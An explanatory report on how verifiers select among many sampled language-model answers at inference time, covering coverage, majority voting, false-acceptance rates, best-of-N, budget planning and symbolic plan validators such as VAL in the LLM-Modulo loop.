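# Where verifiers for inference-time scaling come from: symbolic checkers, trained classifiers and generated code

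## What does a verifier do when a system generates many candidates?

A language model often gives different answers to the same question because it draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. Inference-time scaling, also called test-time scaling, takes advantage of this variation by using more computation to answer a question instead of training a larger model. The simplest method is to ask the model the same question many times, but the system must return one answer, so it needs a way to choose among the candidates.

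In what artificial intelligence researchers call generate-and-test, a model called the generator proposes N candidates. A verifier then accepts, rejects or scores each of them without access to the right answer, and the system submits one. To succeed, the system must generate a correct candidate and then select it. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) calls these two requirements coverage and aggregation quality. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) expresses the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it if it does. Drawing more samples raises the first probability but may not raise the second, which depends on the verifier.

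### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If every attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A generator that gets a problem right one time in a hundred reaches 63% coverage after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000.

The standard measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks for repairs to real software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct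 rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. These models are long out of date, so the trend matters more than the absolute numbers. Coverage kept climbing as the number of samples grew by several orders of magnitude, but each further gain required multiplying the number of samples. The Pythia models, which had probably seen little code in training, solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, and a verifier can't help in such cases because there is no correct candidate to select.

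Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, is lower than the average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average, and if all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculates coverage from the success rate on each problem and gets 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample. Extra attempts help most on problems of medium difficulty.

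### Majority voting, and where it stalls

The cheapest way to choose uses no verifier. Majority voting, or self-consistency, submits whichever final answer occurs most often among the N. (Some authors, Iyengar among them, count the vote itself as a kind of verifier. It never examines a candidate, though, only how many others agree with it.)

Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 responses to one question, eight of them correct, in which nine responses drawn at random vote. If the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they give 12 different answers, it is right 97.8% of the time, even though the generator is equally accurate in both cases.

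The same example explains why voting stops improving. As N grows, the vote on each problem settles on the model's most common answer, so accuracy levels off at the share of problems where that answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this the modal ceiling and measure it on stored samples. With 256 attempts per problem from the very small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the 500 problems in MATH-500, coverage reached 88%, while voting levelled off at 45% by about the 64th attempt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached full coverage while voting stayed at 87%. Brown and colleagues had already found this pattern in 2024 without explaining it. When they increased the number of samples on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose by more than 15 points, but the largest gain from voting or from a model trained to score answers was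 from 40.50% to 41.41%.

When the most common answer to a problem is wrong, adding votes lowers accuracy, because a small sample sometimes picks the right answer by luck and a larger one is less likely to. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this for most of the hard science problems in its tests of small models. The paper also tested two signals that need little computation, the level of agreement among the samples and the model's uncertainty over individual tokens, but neither showed which problems to leave out of the vote.

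In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), the majority vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time, averaged across three models, and at least one of the 16 was correct in 87.7% of cases. A perfect verifier would therefore have added about nine points. In the remaining 12% of cases, there was no correct answer to select. This gain is worthwhile but modest, and the gap in the older MATH results is far larger, so the value of a verifier depends heavily on the generator and the task.

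Voting also requires answers that can match. Numerical answers are easy to compare, but two correct programs may have hardly a line in common, so counting identical copies does little to identify a correct one.

### Accepting, ranking and two ways to be wrong

A verifier can give each candidate a verdict or a score. If it gives verdicts, the system submits one of the accepted candidates, perhaps at random, and can abstain if there are none. If it gives scores, the system usually submits the highest-scoring candidate, a procedure known as best-of-N. This only requires the verifier to rank candidates for the same problem correctly, which is easier than applying a fixed standard across problems. However, best-of-N always submits something, even when all N candidates are wrong. A threshold turns scores into verdicts, and raising it rejects more wrong candidates but also more correct ones.

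Two terms from logic describe those errors. A verifier is sound if it accepts only candidates that meet the specification, which states what counts as correct, and complete if it accepts every candidate that meets it. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust against mathematical specifications. Verus is sound, because any program it accepts meets its specification on every permitted input, but it is not complete, because it may reject a correct program. Unit tests, which run a program on a few chosen inputs and check the results, are not sound, because a program can pass on those inputs and fail on others. They can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, some of these solutions failed, partly because the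 tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several.

Soundness is relative to the specification. If the specification of a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order, a sound verifier will accept a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list meets the specification.

Models trained to judge candidates seldom earn either word outright. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) therefore treats completeness as a matter of degree, with full completeness meaning that the verifier accepts essentially all the reasoning that a reference reasoner counts as correct, and asks for its guarantees with high probability instead of certainty. For measurement, two rates do the same job. The true-acceptance rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false-acceptance rate is the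 share of wrong candidates that it accepts. If the specification captures what people want, a sound verifier has a false-acceptance rate of zero and a complete one a true-acceptance rate of 100%. (From these rates and the generator's own success rate, Iyengar derives a formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer.)

A verifier's false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong candidates it accepts, is easy to confuse with the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), small models wrote programs, public tests accepted or rejected them, and a final set of tests graded them. For a model named Ornith, the public tests accepted 69 programs, 25 of them wrong, and rejected 39, all of them wrong. The tests therefore accepted all 44 correct programs, a true-acceptance rate of 100% in this sample, and 25 of the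 64 wrong ones, a false-acceptance rate of 39%. The paper instead reports the share of accepted programs that are wrong, 25 of 69 or 36%, which also depends on how often the generator fails. For the other model, Gemma, the public tests accepted 11 of 67 wrong programs, or 16%. The counts are small, but they suggest that the false-acceptance rate depends on the generator as well as the verifier, because tests catch some models' mistakes more often than others'.

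### Why an answer key does not help

The coverage figures for MATH and GSM8K depend on an answer key. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as covered when any sample matched the recorded answer, a check they call an oracle verifier. This is the right way to measure which problems a generator can solve, but a new problem has no recorded answer, and if it had one, there would be no need to generate candidates. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) accordingly defines verification at inference time as judging candidates without ground-truth labels.

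A verifier can sort through candidates because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. A hard Sudoku takes a while to solve, but anyone can check a full grid against the rules in a minute without knowing the solution. A proof checker does the same for formal mathematics. Bay and Yearick point out that most domains have no such convenient check, and that the available verifiers often score a stand-in for correctness. This is why Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask who does the verifying, and with what guarantees, in every generate-and-test system, including their own LLM-Modulo framework.

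The same verifiers can also supply rewards in training. A developer has the model attempt many problems, checks the results, and adjusts the model's parameters to make accepted answers more likely. Wilf and colleagues use Verus to train a model only on programs it has accepted. This report covers inference time, when the generator stays fixed and the verifier selects among its candidates.

### A small example: Blocksworld

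Blocksworld is a toy problem that planning researchers have used for decades. Blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a gripper can hold one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the gripper is not holding it. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules as four actions, each with preconditions that must hold before the action and effects that hold after it.

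| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear and on the table; the gripper is empty | The gripper holds X; X is no longer clear or on the table |
| Put down X | The gripper holds X | X is on the table and clear; the gripper is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The gripper holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the gripper is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the gripper is empty | The gripper holds X; Y is clear; X is no longer clear or on Y |

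A plan is correct if each action's preconditions hold at the moment of its execution and the goal holds at the end.

In a problem with three blocks, C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The shortest correct plan has four steps: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, and stack A on B. A candidate that begins by picking up A fails at the first step because C is on top of A. One that unstacks C from A, stacks C on B and stops there makes only legal moves but doesn't reach the goal. Another unstacks C from A, stacks it on B, unstacks it again, puts it down, and then moves A onto B, which is correct but takes two more steps than necessary.

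Two crude verifiers show that a verifier can be sound or complete without being both. One compares each candidate with a stored copy of the four-step plan. It is sound because it accepts nothing incorrect, but it is not complete because it rejects the correct six-step plan. The other checks only that every move is legal. It accepts every correct plan, so it is complete, but it also accepts the incorrect plan that leaves C on B, so it is not sound.

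People can write a better verifier for this puzzle by hand, train a model to do the checking, or have a language model write the checking code. VAL, the hand-written plan validator that Valmeekam and colleagues use, would reject the plan that starts by picking up A and name the unmet precondition. In *Learning and Leveraging Verifiers to Improve Planning Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models*, Arora and Kambhampati (2023) trained a classifier on legal Blocksworld moves and on random moves that they presumed illegal. Their verifier can accept illegal moves and reject legal ones. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) obtained legality checkers for 145 text games by having a language model write the code and revise it using the game's feedback on which moves were illegal.

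## How accurate must a verifier be for more samples to help?

A classifier that sometimes accepts illegal Blocksworld moves can still improve a planner's results. How much it helps on a given task depends on the solve rate p (the chance that a single candidate is correct), the true-acceptance rate t, and the false-acceptance rate f. Iyengar combines them in an exact formula for a system that draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system abstains, which counts as a failure.

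### The success formula and its ceiling

A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts a candidate with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

The system has something to submit unless the verifier rejects all N candidates, which happens with probability (1 − s)^N. Picking at random among the accepted candidates amounts to shuffling all N and taking the first accepted one. That candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many rejections came before it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

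success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. Extra samples make it more likely that the system has a candidate to submit, but not that an accepted candidate is correct.

The derivation assumes that a task's candidates are independent and share the same p, t and f. Repeated sampling from one prompt fits this assumption well, but a generator that sees its earlier failures does not. Iyengar also warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers may bias the result, especially when N is large.

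With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a is 0.18 and s is 0.22, so ten candidates give a success rate of 75% and the ceiling is 82%. On a harder task with p = 0.02, the same verifier has a ceiling of only 27%. It still rejects 95% of wrong candidates, but wrong candidates are so common that they make up almost three-quarters of what it accepts. Cutting f to 0.001 raises the ceiling on the harder task to 95%.

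| Candidates drawn | p = 0.2, f = 0.05 | p = 0.02, f = 0.05 | p = 0.02, f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 75% | 13% | 17% |
| 100 | 82% | 27% | 81% |
| Ceiling | 82% | 27% | 95% |

On the hard task, the two verifiers perform similarly with ten candidates but are 54 points apart with 100. Iyengar proves more generally that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times f, where N is the number of candidates and f is the false-acceptance rate. With few candidates, the success rate is therefore almost what it would be if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer.

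### Why hard tasks need very low false acceptance

The ceiling is easier to work out as odds. The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are the odds that any candidate is correct, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. For a ceiling of 90%, or odds of nine to one, a verifier with t = 0.9 can accept at most 2.5% of wrong candidates when p is 0.2, 0.2% when p is 0.02, and 0.01% when p is 0.001.

Halving t lowers these odds as much as doubling f. In practice t matters less, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the odds by less than a quarter, while f can easily differ a hundredfold between two verifiers. If f is zero, the ceiling is 100% even for a verifier that rejects most correct candidates, as long as it accepts some of them.

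False rejection mostly increases the number of samples needed. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system which draws until the verifier accepts needs 1/s candidates on average, where s is the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate. In the example with p = 0.02 and f = 0.001, that is 53 candidates. If the verifier accepts correct candidates half as often (t = 0.45), the average rises to 100, but the accuracy ceiling only drops from 95% to 90%.

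Their analysis expresses the benefit of verification in terms of t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. In the notation used here, the ceiling exceeds the solve rate by p(1 − p)(t − f)/s. A verifier that accepts right and wrong candidates equally often adds nothing, and one that accepts wrong candidates more often does harm. The index alone is a poor guide, however. The two verifiers for the hard task have similar indices, 0.85 and 0.899, but their ceilings are 27% and 95%.

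Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the same difference between precision and solve rate on real models and called it verifier gain. They tested each of 12 language models as a generator with each of the 12 as a verifier. The generator retried until the verifier accepted an answer, for up to ten attempts, and if the verifier accepted none, they kept the last. Verifier gain tracked the actual improvement considerably better with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since it describes the limit of unlimited attempts. Estimating it takes little compute because it requires only one round of verification.

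*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that a verifier's false acceptances can do more harm than its false rejections. The paper studies how to share a fixed number of attempts among many problems when a verifier shows which ones are already solved. A system that uses past runs of a related model to find the solvable problems, and concentrates on those, solves more than one that takes turns. On MATH with the weak model Pythia-1.4B, its advantage was 11.1 points with a perfect verifier and 12.1 points with one that rejected 20% of correct answers. The advantage fell to 6.7 points when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and to 0.6 points at 5%. Three other hard sets of problems showed the same pattern.

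This happens because a problem leaves the queue once the verifier accepts an answer to it. With a 5% false acceptance rate and 16 attempts per problem, more than half of the hopeless problems leave with a wrong answer. This makes taking turns look better than it should, because the system saves attempts on those problems by submitting wrong answers to them.

Trained scorers often miss these targets on hard problems. Bae took the problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30% of the time and set each scorer's threshold so that about 1% of wrong answers passed. On MATH-500, the best scorer then accepted 15% of correct answers, a t/f of about 15. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same scorer accepted 2% of correct answers, a t/f of about 2. The average solve rate on these GPQA problems was 12%, so the formula puts the ceiling near 21%, and reaching even that would take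 a great many samples because the verifier accepts so few answers.

### Picking the top score

Best-of-N submits the highest-scoring candidate, so it has no fixed threshold and no single t and f. A scoring verifier has one pair of t and f values for each possible threshold, and plotting t against f across all thresholds gives its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Strict thresholds lie near the origin, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, and lax ones lie near the opposite corner, where it accepts almost everything.

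The winning score tends to rise as N grows, so best-of-N acts like a rising threshold, and eventually only the highest-scoring candidates matter. Iyengar proves that the success rate converges to the precision among those candidates, regardless of how well the verifier scores the rest. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same limit from the ROC curve. The limit is the precision ceiling with t/f replaced by the curve's slope at the origin. If some correct candidates outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

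Two hypothetical verifiers show how much this can matter when the solve rate is 0.2. Each gives some candidates a top mark and all others the same low mark, with ties broken at random. The first gives the top mark to 5% of correct candidates and 0.1% of wrong ones, and the second to 40% of correct candidates and 4% of wrong ones. With ten candidates, the first verifier selects a correct answer 27% of the time and the second 54%, because the first usually gives none of the ten a top mark. With 1,000 candidates, the first reaches 93%, while the second levels off at 71%.

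Accuracy at small N is a poor guide to accuracy at large N. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without knowledge of the verifier's ROC curve near the origin, any accuracy observed up to some sampling budget could be followed by eventual perfection or eventual failure. If the curve is assumed to be concave, accuracy cannot decline, but it could still become perfect. In their experiments, Qwen3-1.7B answered GSM8K questions, and two larger models, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, scored the answers from 0 to 10. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy at low budgets and diverged only as the budget grew.

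They also compare best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws candidates one at a time until one clears a threshold. For a concave curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate for the same average number of samples, and the two methods reach the same accuracy in the limit. Rejection sampling can stop early when it finds a good candidate, which leaves more samples for cases where the first candidates fail. However, the number of samples is unpredictable, and drawing them in parallel is hard.

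Choosing the highest-scoring sample can work well in practice. Iyengar examined stored attempts by a software agent at SWE-bench Verified, a vetted set of repair tasks from real projects, with a language model scoring each patch. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every fixed threshold tested, and with 16 it beat the best threshold by 4.4 points. Its performance was harder to forecast, and a forecast that assumed bell-shaped tails for the scores was 7 points too low at 16 attempts, because the result depends on a few extreme scores that a small sample barely covers.

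### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Like the coverage formula, the success formula applies to one task at a time, so using an average solve rate can produce badly wrong results. Suppose half the tasks have a solve rate of 0.38 and half 0.02, which still averages 0.2, and the verifier again has t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. The ceilings are 92% and 27%, which average 59%, compared with the 82% calculated from the average solve rate. With ten candidates per task, the success rate is 52%, compared with 75% calculated from the average solve rate.

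Precision measured over a whole benchmark has the same flaw. In this example, 82% of all accepted candidates are correct, because most come from the easy tasks. But the system must also answer each hard task, where most accepted candidates are wrong.

A verifier's error rates can also change with the task. In the software repair data, the scoring model was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. Iyengar's forecasts of success at fixed thresholds were off by an average of 5.4 points with one pair of error rates for all issues, and by 2.7 points when the rates could vary by issue.

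### When wrong answers carry a cost

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its program passed the tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems with a few unit tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge whether a program was actually correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

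Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, largely because of problems whose original tests were poor. For several models, programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so no number of retries could match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o answer. The wrong programs that passed were also worse written on average, with more violations of instructions about naming, comments and line length than the correct ones.

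In the second experiment, the system submitted the first program to pass, earned 1 point if it was correct, and lost between 0 and 8 points if it was wrong. If nothing passed within K attempts, it scored zero. The best K was small even though computation carried no penalty. With a 4-point penalty for a wrong program, the best K was at most five for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown. At high enough penalties, the best K was zero, so the system scored best by making no attempts.

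A fifth attempt can be worse than a first, even though the generator has no memory of the others, because tasks differ in difficulty and the system doesn't know how hard each one is. On any single task, every attempt has the same expected value. That value is positive if the odds that an accepted program is correct exceed the ratio of the harm from a wrong program to the benefit from a correct one, so the system should either keep trying until a program is accepted or not try at all. Across a mix of tasks, the best number of attempts lies between these extremes. Easy tasks tend to produce an accepted program at once, so a rejection is evidence that the task is hard, and on hard tasks more of the accepted programs are wrong.

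Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that uses values measured for Llama-3.1-8B. 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. After one rejection, the probability that the task is easy falls from 58% to 17%, so a program accepted on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time, and one accepted on the third only 42%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. It should stop after one if the harm is twice the benefit, and make no attempts if the harm is ten times the benefit.

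These optima vary by model. For the Code Llama and Cohere Command families, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose much more slowly with K, and the best K was far higher when mistakes carried a small penalty. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. The experiments used human-written tests for rather simple problems, and the relative penalties for mistakes were hypothetical, so the finding that an optimum exists and can be low is more likely to apply elsewhere than any particular value of K.

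### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

In 2026 Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval and MBPP programs and found what seems to be the opposite trend. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between strength and this share was 0.97 on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. Models fell in the same order on the public tests of CodeContests.

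Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they reported the share of accepted programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that are accepted (the false-acceptance rate). Both trends can hold at once. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of tasks and the tests accept 3% of its wrong programs, while a strong model solves 90% and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs. If the tests accept every correct program, 21% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs are harder to detect, presumably because they are near misses, but there are far fewer of them.

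For verifiers that give scores, the effect depends largely on where the threshold is set. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B using 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. Iyengar then reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers then passed more often with only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would give. The reward models had been scoring all of the larger model's answers higher, whether right or wrong. A developer can correct for that by resetting the threshold whenever the generator changes, but this doesn't work for unit tests, which have no threshold.

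### Planning a budget from a small pilot

All these results depend on quantities that vary by task, generator and verifier, so a general rule such as "always use the strongest model" is likely to fail somewhere. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, instead starts by measuring these quantities in a pilot, typically with 32 candidates for each task in a set with known answers. SPLIT uses the pilot to estimate how solve rates vary, how often the verifier errs, and how much different generators' failures overlap. It then uses the success formula to predict the result of each way of using the budget, and picks the best. The options include which models to sample, how many candidates to draw, how many times to run the verifier, and how strict a threshold to set.

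Iyengar calibrated the planner on half the tasks in each benchmark and tested its choices on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each choice lost on average compared with the best option in hindsight.

| Setting | Planner | A fixed rule | Loss from that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | Strongest model | 12.35 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | Most accurate model for its cost | 3.74 |
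| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | One judge call per candidate | 2.58 |
| SWE-bench Verified, patch scorer | 0.33 | Threshold of 0.5 | 2.62 |

On MATH, a small budget doesn't cover even one sample from the strongest model, so a fixed rule that always uses that model submits nothing, while the planner draws three samples from a smaller model and gets 36% right. In the software repair tasks, a fixed verifier threshold of 0.5 lowers the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when there is only one attempt, because the verifier rejects some correct patches and there is no other patch to submit. The planner skips the verifier when there is one attempt, uses a lenient threshold for two, and uses a stricter one for four or more.

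It also avoids overestimating the benefit of combining different models. Adding Gemma-7B to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH would raise success by 5 points if the two failed independently, but the gain was 1.6 points because they mostly fail on the same problems.

Some of the planner's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. With real tests on CodeContests, it beat "always use the strongest model" by only 0.32 points, which could be due to chance. The table also reports only the best version of the planner for each setting. For software repair, the version that assumes the same verifier error rates on every task lost 2.36 points, hardly better than the fixed threshold. A version that chooses between the two assumptions automatically lost 0.56 points, which is probably a fairer guide to what a new user would get.

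The planner is better at ranking options than at predicting their results. Its predictions for CodeContests were often several points off, but the errors were similar for all the options, so their order stayed mostly intact. When a simulated verifier capped success, the planner's average error was 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a simple extrapolated curve. With real tests on CodeContests, its advantage shrank to 0.6 points, and for top-score selection on software repair the simple curve was more accurate.

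A system can stop working on a task once the verifier accepts a candidate, since further samples can't raise the precision of what the verifier accepts. In simulations on CodeContests, this saved 5% to 25% of the budget at about the same success rate. When the system also used the saved budget on unsolved tasks and updated its choice of generator along the way, success rose by 0.56 points on average.

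The pilot must resemble the eventual use. Iyengar tried to predict how many SWE-bench issues a pool of 175 agent systems would solve together, using only the oldest systems as the pilot. With small pilots, the forecasts from every method were far too low because the later systems were much stronger.

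## What does a hand-written symbolic checker guarantee?

A verifier that never accepts a wrong candidate has a precision ceiling of 100%, even if the generator rarely succeeds. The most direct way to build one is to write a program that checks each candidate against the rules of the task. Such a symbolic verifier needs no training examples and returns the same result each time it checks the same candidate, but it guarantees only what its rules cover. Planning and formal mathematics have the most mature examples.

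### Checking a plan step by step

Howey, Long and Fox built VAL, a plan validator, for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, 2005). VAL reads a domain description, which lists every action with its preconditions and effects, and a problem description, which gives the starting state and the goal. People write both in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation.

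A validator holds the state as a set of facts and treats anything outside the set as false. In the three-block problem from earlier, where the goal is to have A on B, the set starts with six facts: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, C is clear, B is clear, and the gripper is empty. For each action in the plan, the validator checks whether the set contains all the action's preconditions. If it does, the validator deletes the facts the action makes false and adds the facts it makes true.

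| Action | Needs | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C is on A; C is clear; gripper is empty | C is on A; C is clear; gripper is empty | Gripper holds C; A is clear |
| Put down C | Gripper holds C | Gripper holds C | C is on the table; C is clear; gripper is empty |
| Pick up A | A is clear; A is on the table; gripper is empty | A is clear; A is on the table; gripper is empty | Gripper holds A |
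| Stack A on B | Gripper holds A; B is clear | Gripper holds A; B is clear | A is on B; A is clear; gripper is empty |

After the last action the set contains "A is on B", so the goal holds and the validator accepts the plan.

A plan that begins by picking up A fails at once, because "A is clear" is not in the starting set. On its simplest setting VAL reports only that the plan has failed, but it can also name the action and the missing fact. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) puts such reports into plain English for a language model to read. In that format, the message for this plan is:

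> The above plan is invalid. The following action at step 1 has an unmet ...

VAL can also report a goal that the plan leaves unmet or an action applied to the wrong type of object, as *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) explains. For example, it would report an unmet goal for the plan that moves C onto B and stops there. For a complicated precondition, VAL's advice mode lists the false parts and shows whether the planner must fix all of them or only one. In general, VAL identifies the conditions that must become true but not the actions that would achieve them.

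This procedure is sound and complete relative to the domain description. It takes one pass through the plan, while every known general method for finding plans can take exponentially long. The remaining risk is a bug in the validator. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) addresses this risk for plans whose actions take time. It defines mathematically what makes such a plan valid and supplies a validator with a computer-checked proof that the code follows the definition.

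### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose connecting a language model to a set of checkers, which they call critics. The model generates a plan and the critics check it. If the plan passes every critic responsible for correctness, the system returns it. Otherwise a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again.

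Hard constraints concern correctness, such as whether each action is possible, whether the timing and resources work out, or whether a program passes its tests. VAL can serve as a hard critic. Soft constraints concern things like style, the user's preferences and how easy a plan is to explain. A language model can act as a soft critic, but Kambhampati and colleagues rule it out as a hard critic because its approval doesn't guarantee correctness.

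The feedback can be a bare rejection, one error, or a list of every error. Some critics can also suggest a change. The controller may pass on the criticisms in turn, summarise them, or word the prompt so that the model tries a different sort of plan.

People work only outside this loop, where they help write the domain description once for each domain and fill gaps in the problem statement once for each problem. Someone who keeps prompting a model until a good plan appears may be doing the planning without realising it. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

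If the hard critics are sound and together cover the whole specification, every plan the system returns is correct, no matter how poor the language model is. The system's completeness depends on the model, which may never propose a correct plan for some solvable problems.

VAL needs a plan in formal notation, and the framework lets a language model translate the plan from ordinary text. The guarantee applies only to the translated plan that VAL checks. A bad translation can cause VAL to reject a good plan, or to approve a formal plan that differs from the text the user reads.

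### What the loop achieved

The first results are from 2023, when Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL on problems it had already failed. They used 50 problems from each of three domains, which were Blocksworld, Logistics and an obfuscated version of Blocksworld. Logistics problems involve moving packages by truck and plane. The obfuscated Blocksworld keeps the same rules but gives the actions misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block.

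| Domain | Solved at first attempt | Failures solved with feedback | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34% | 82% | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 14% | 70% | 3.3 |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 7.0 |

The 82%, which later papers often repeat, is a share of the problems GPT-4 had failed, not of all problems. If the 50 were typical failures, the whole system would solve about 88% of Blocksworld problems, 74% of Logistics problems and 14% of the obfuscated ones. VAL works equally well whatever the actions are called, so the low figure for obfuscated problems is due to the generator. The experiment didn't test GPT-4 retrying without seeing its errors, so it can't show how much the error messages contributed.

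*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam et al., 2024) applied the loop to scheduling, with up to ten rounds. GPT-4o rose from 3% to 40% on planning trips between cities, from 49% to 60% on arranging meetings with friends, and from 56% to 83% on finding a free slot in several calendars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started higher and gained between 8 and 16 points. Gains were small on the hardest intercity trips, those with ten cities, where Claude went from 8 correct out of 200 to 15 and GPT-4o from none to 6. A travel-planning benchmark also showed gains.

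The critics in these tests were the benchmarks' own evaluation code, so the system could check its answers against the rules used to grade them. This is fair as a test of the loop, but a user with a new kind of scheduling problem would first have to write the rules for it.

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) then replaced the generator with o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. On its own, o1-preview solved 98% of the standard Blocksworld problems, so they moved to harder problems, including Blocksworld with up to 20 blocks and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. They ran the loop for at most ten rounds and stopped early when progress levelled off or costs rose.

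| Task | o1-preview alone | With a verifier | Cost alone | Cost with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 steps or more | 24% | 98% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban | 13% | 44% | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4% | 16% | $131 | $535 |

The smaller o1-mini reached only 10% on the same Blocksworld problems with the same verifier, so how much the verifier helped again depended on the generator. When the task is easy enough, a weaker generator with a verifier can still be more accurate and cost less than a stronger one alone. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini with up to 50 rounds of checking got 97% right for $2.48, while o1-mini alone got 94% for $2.70.

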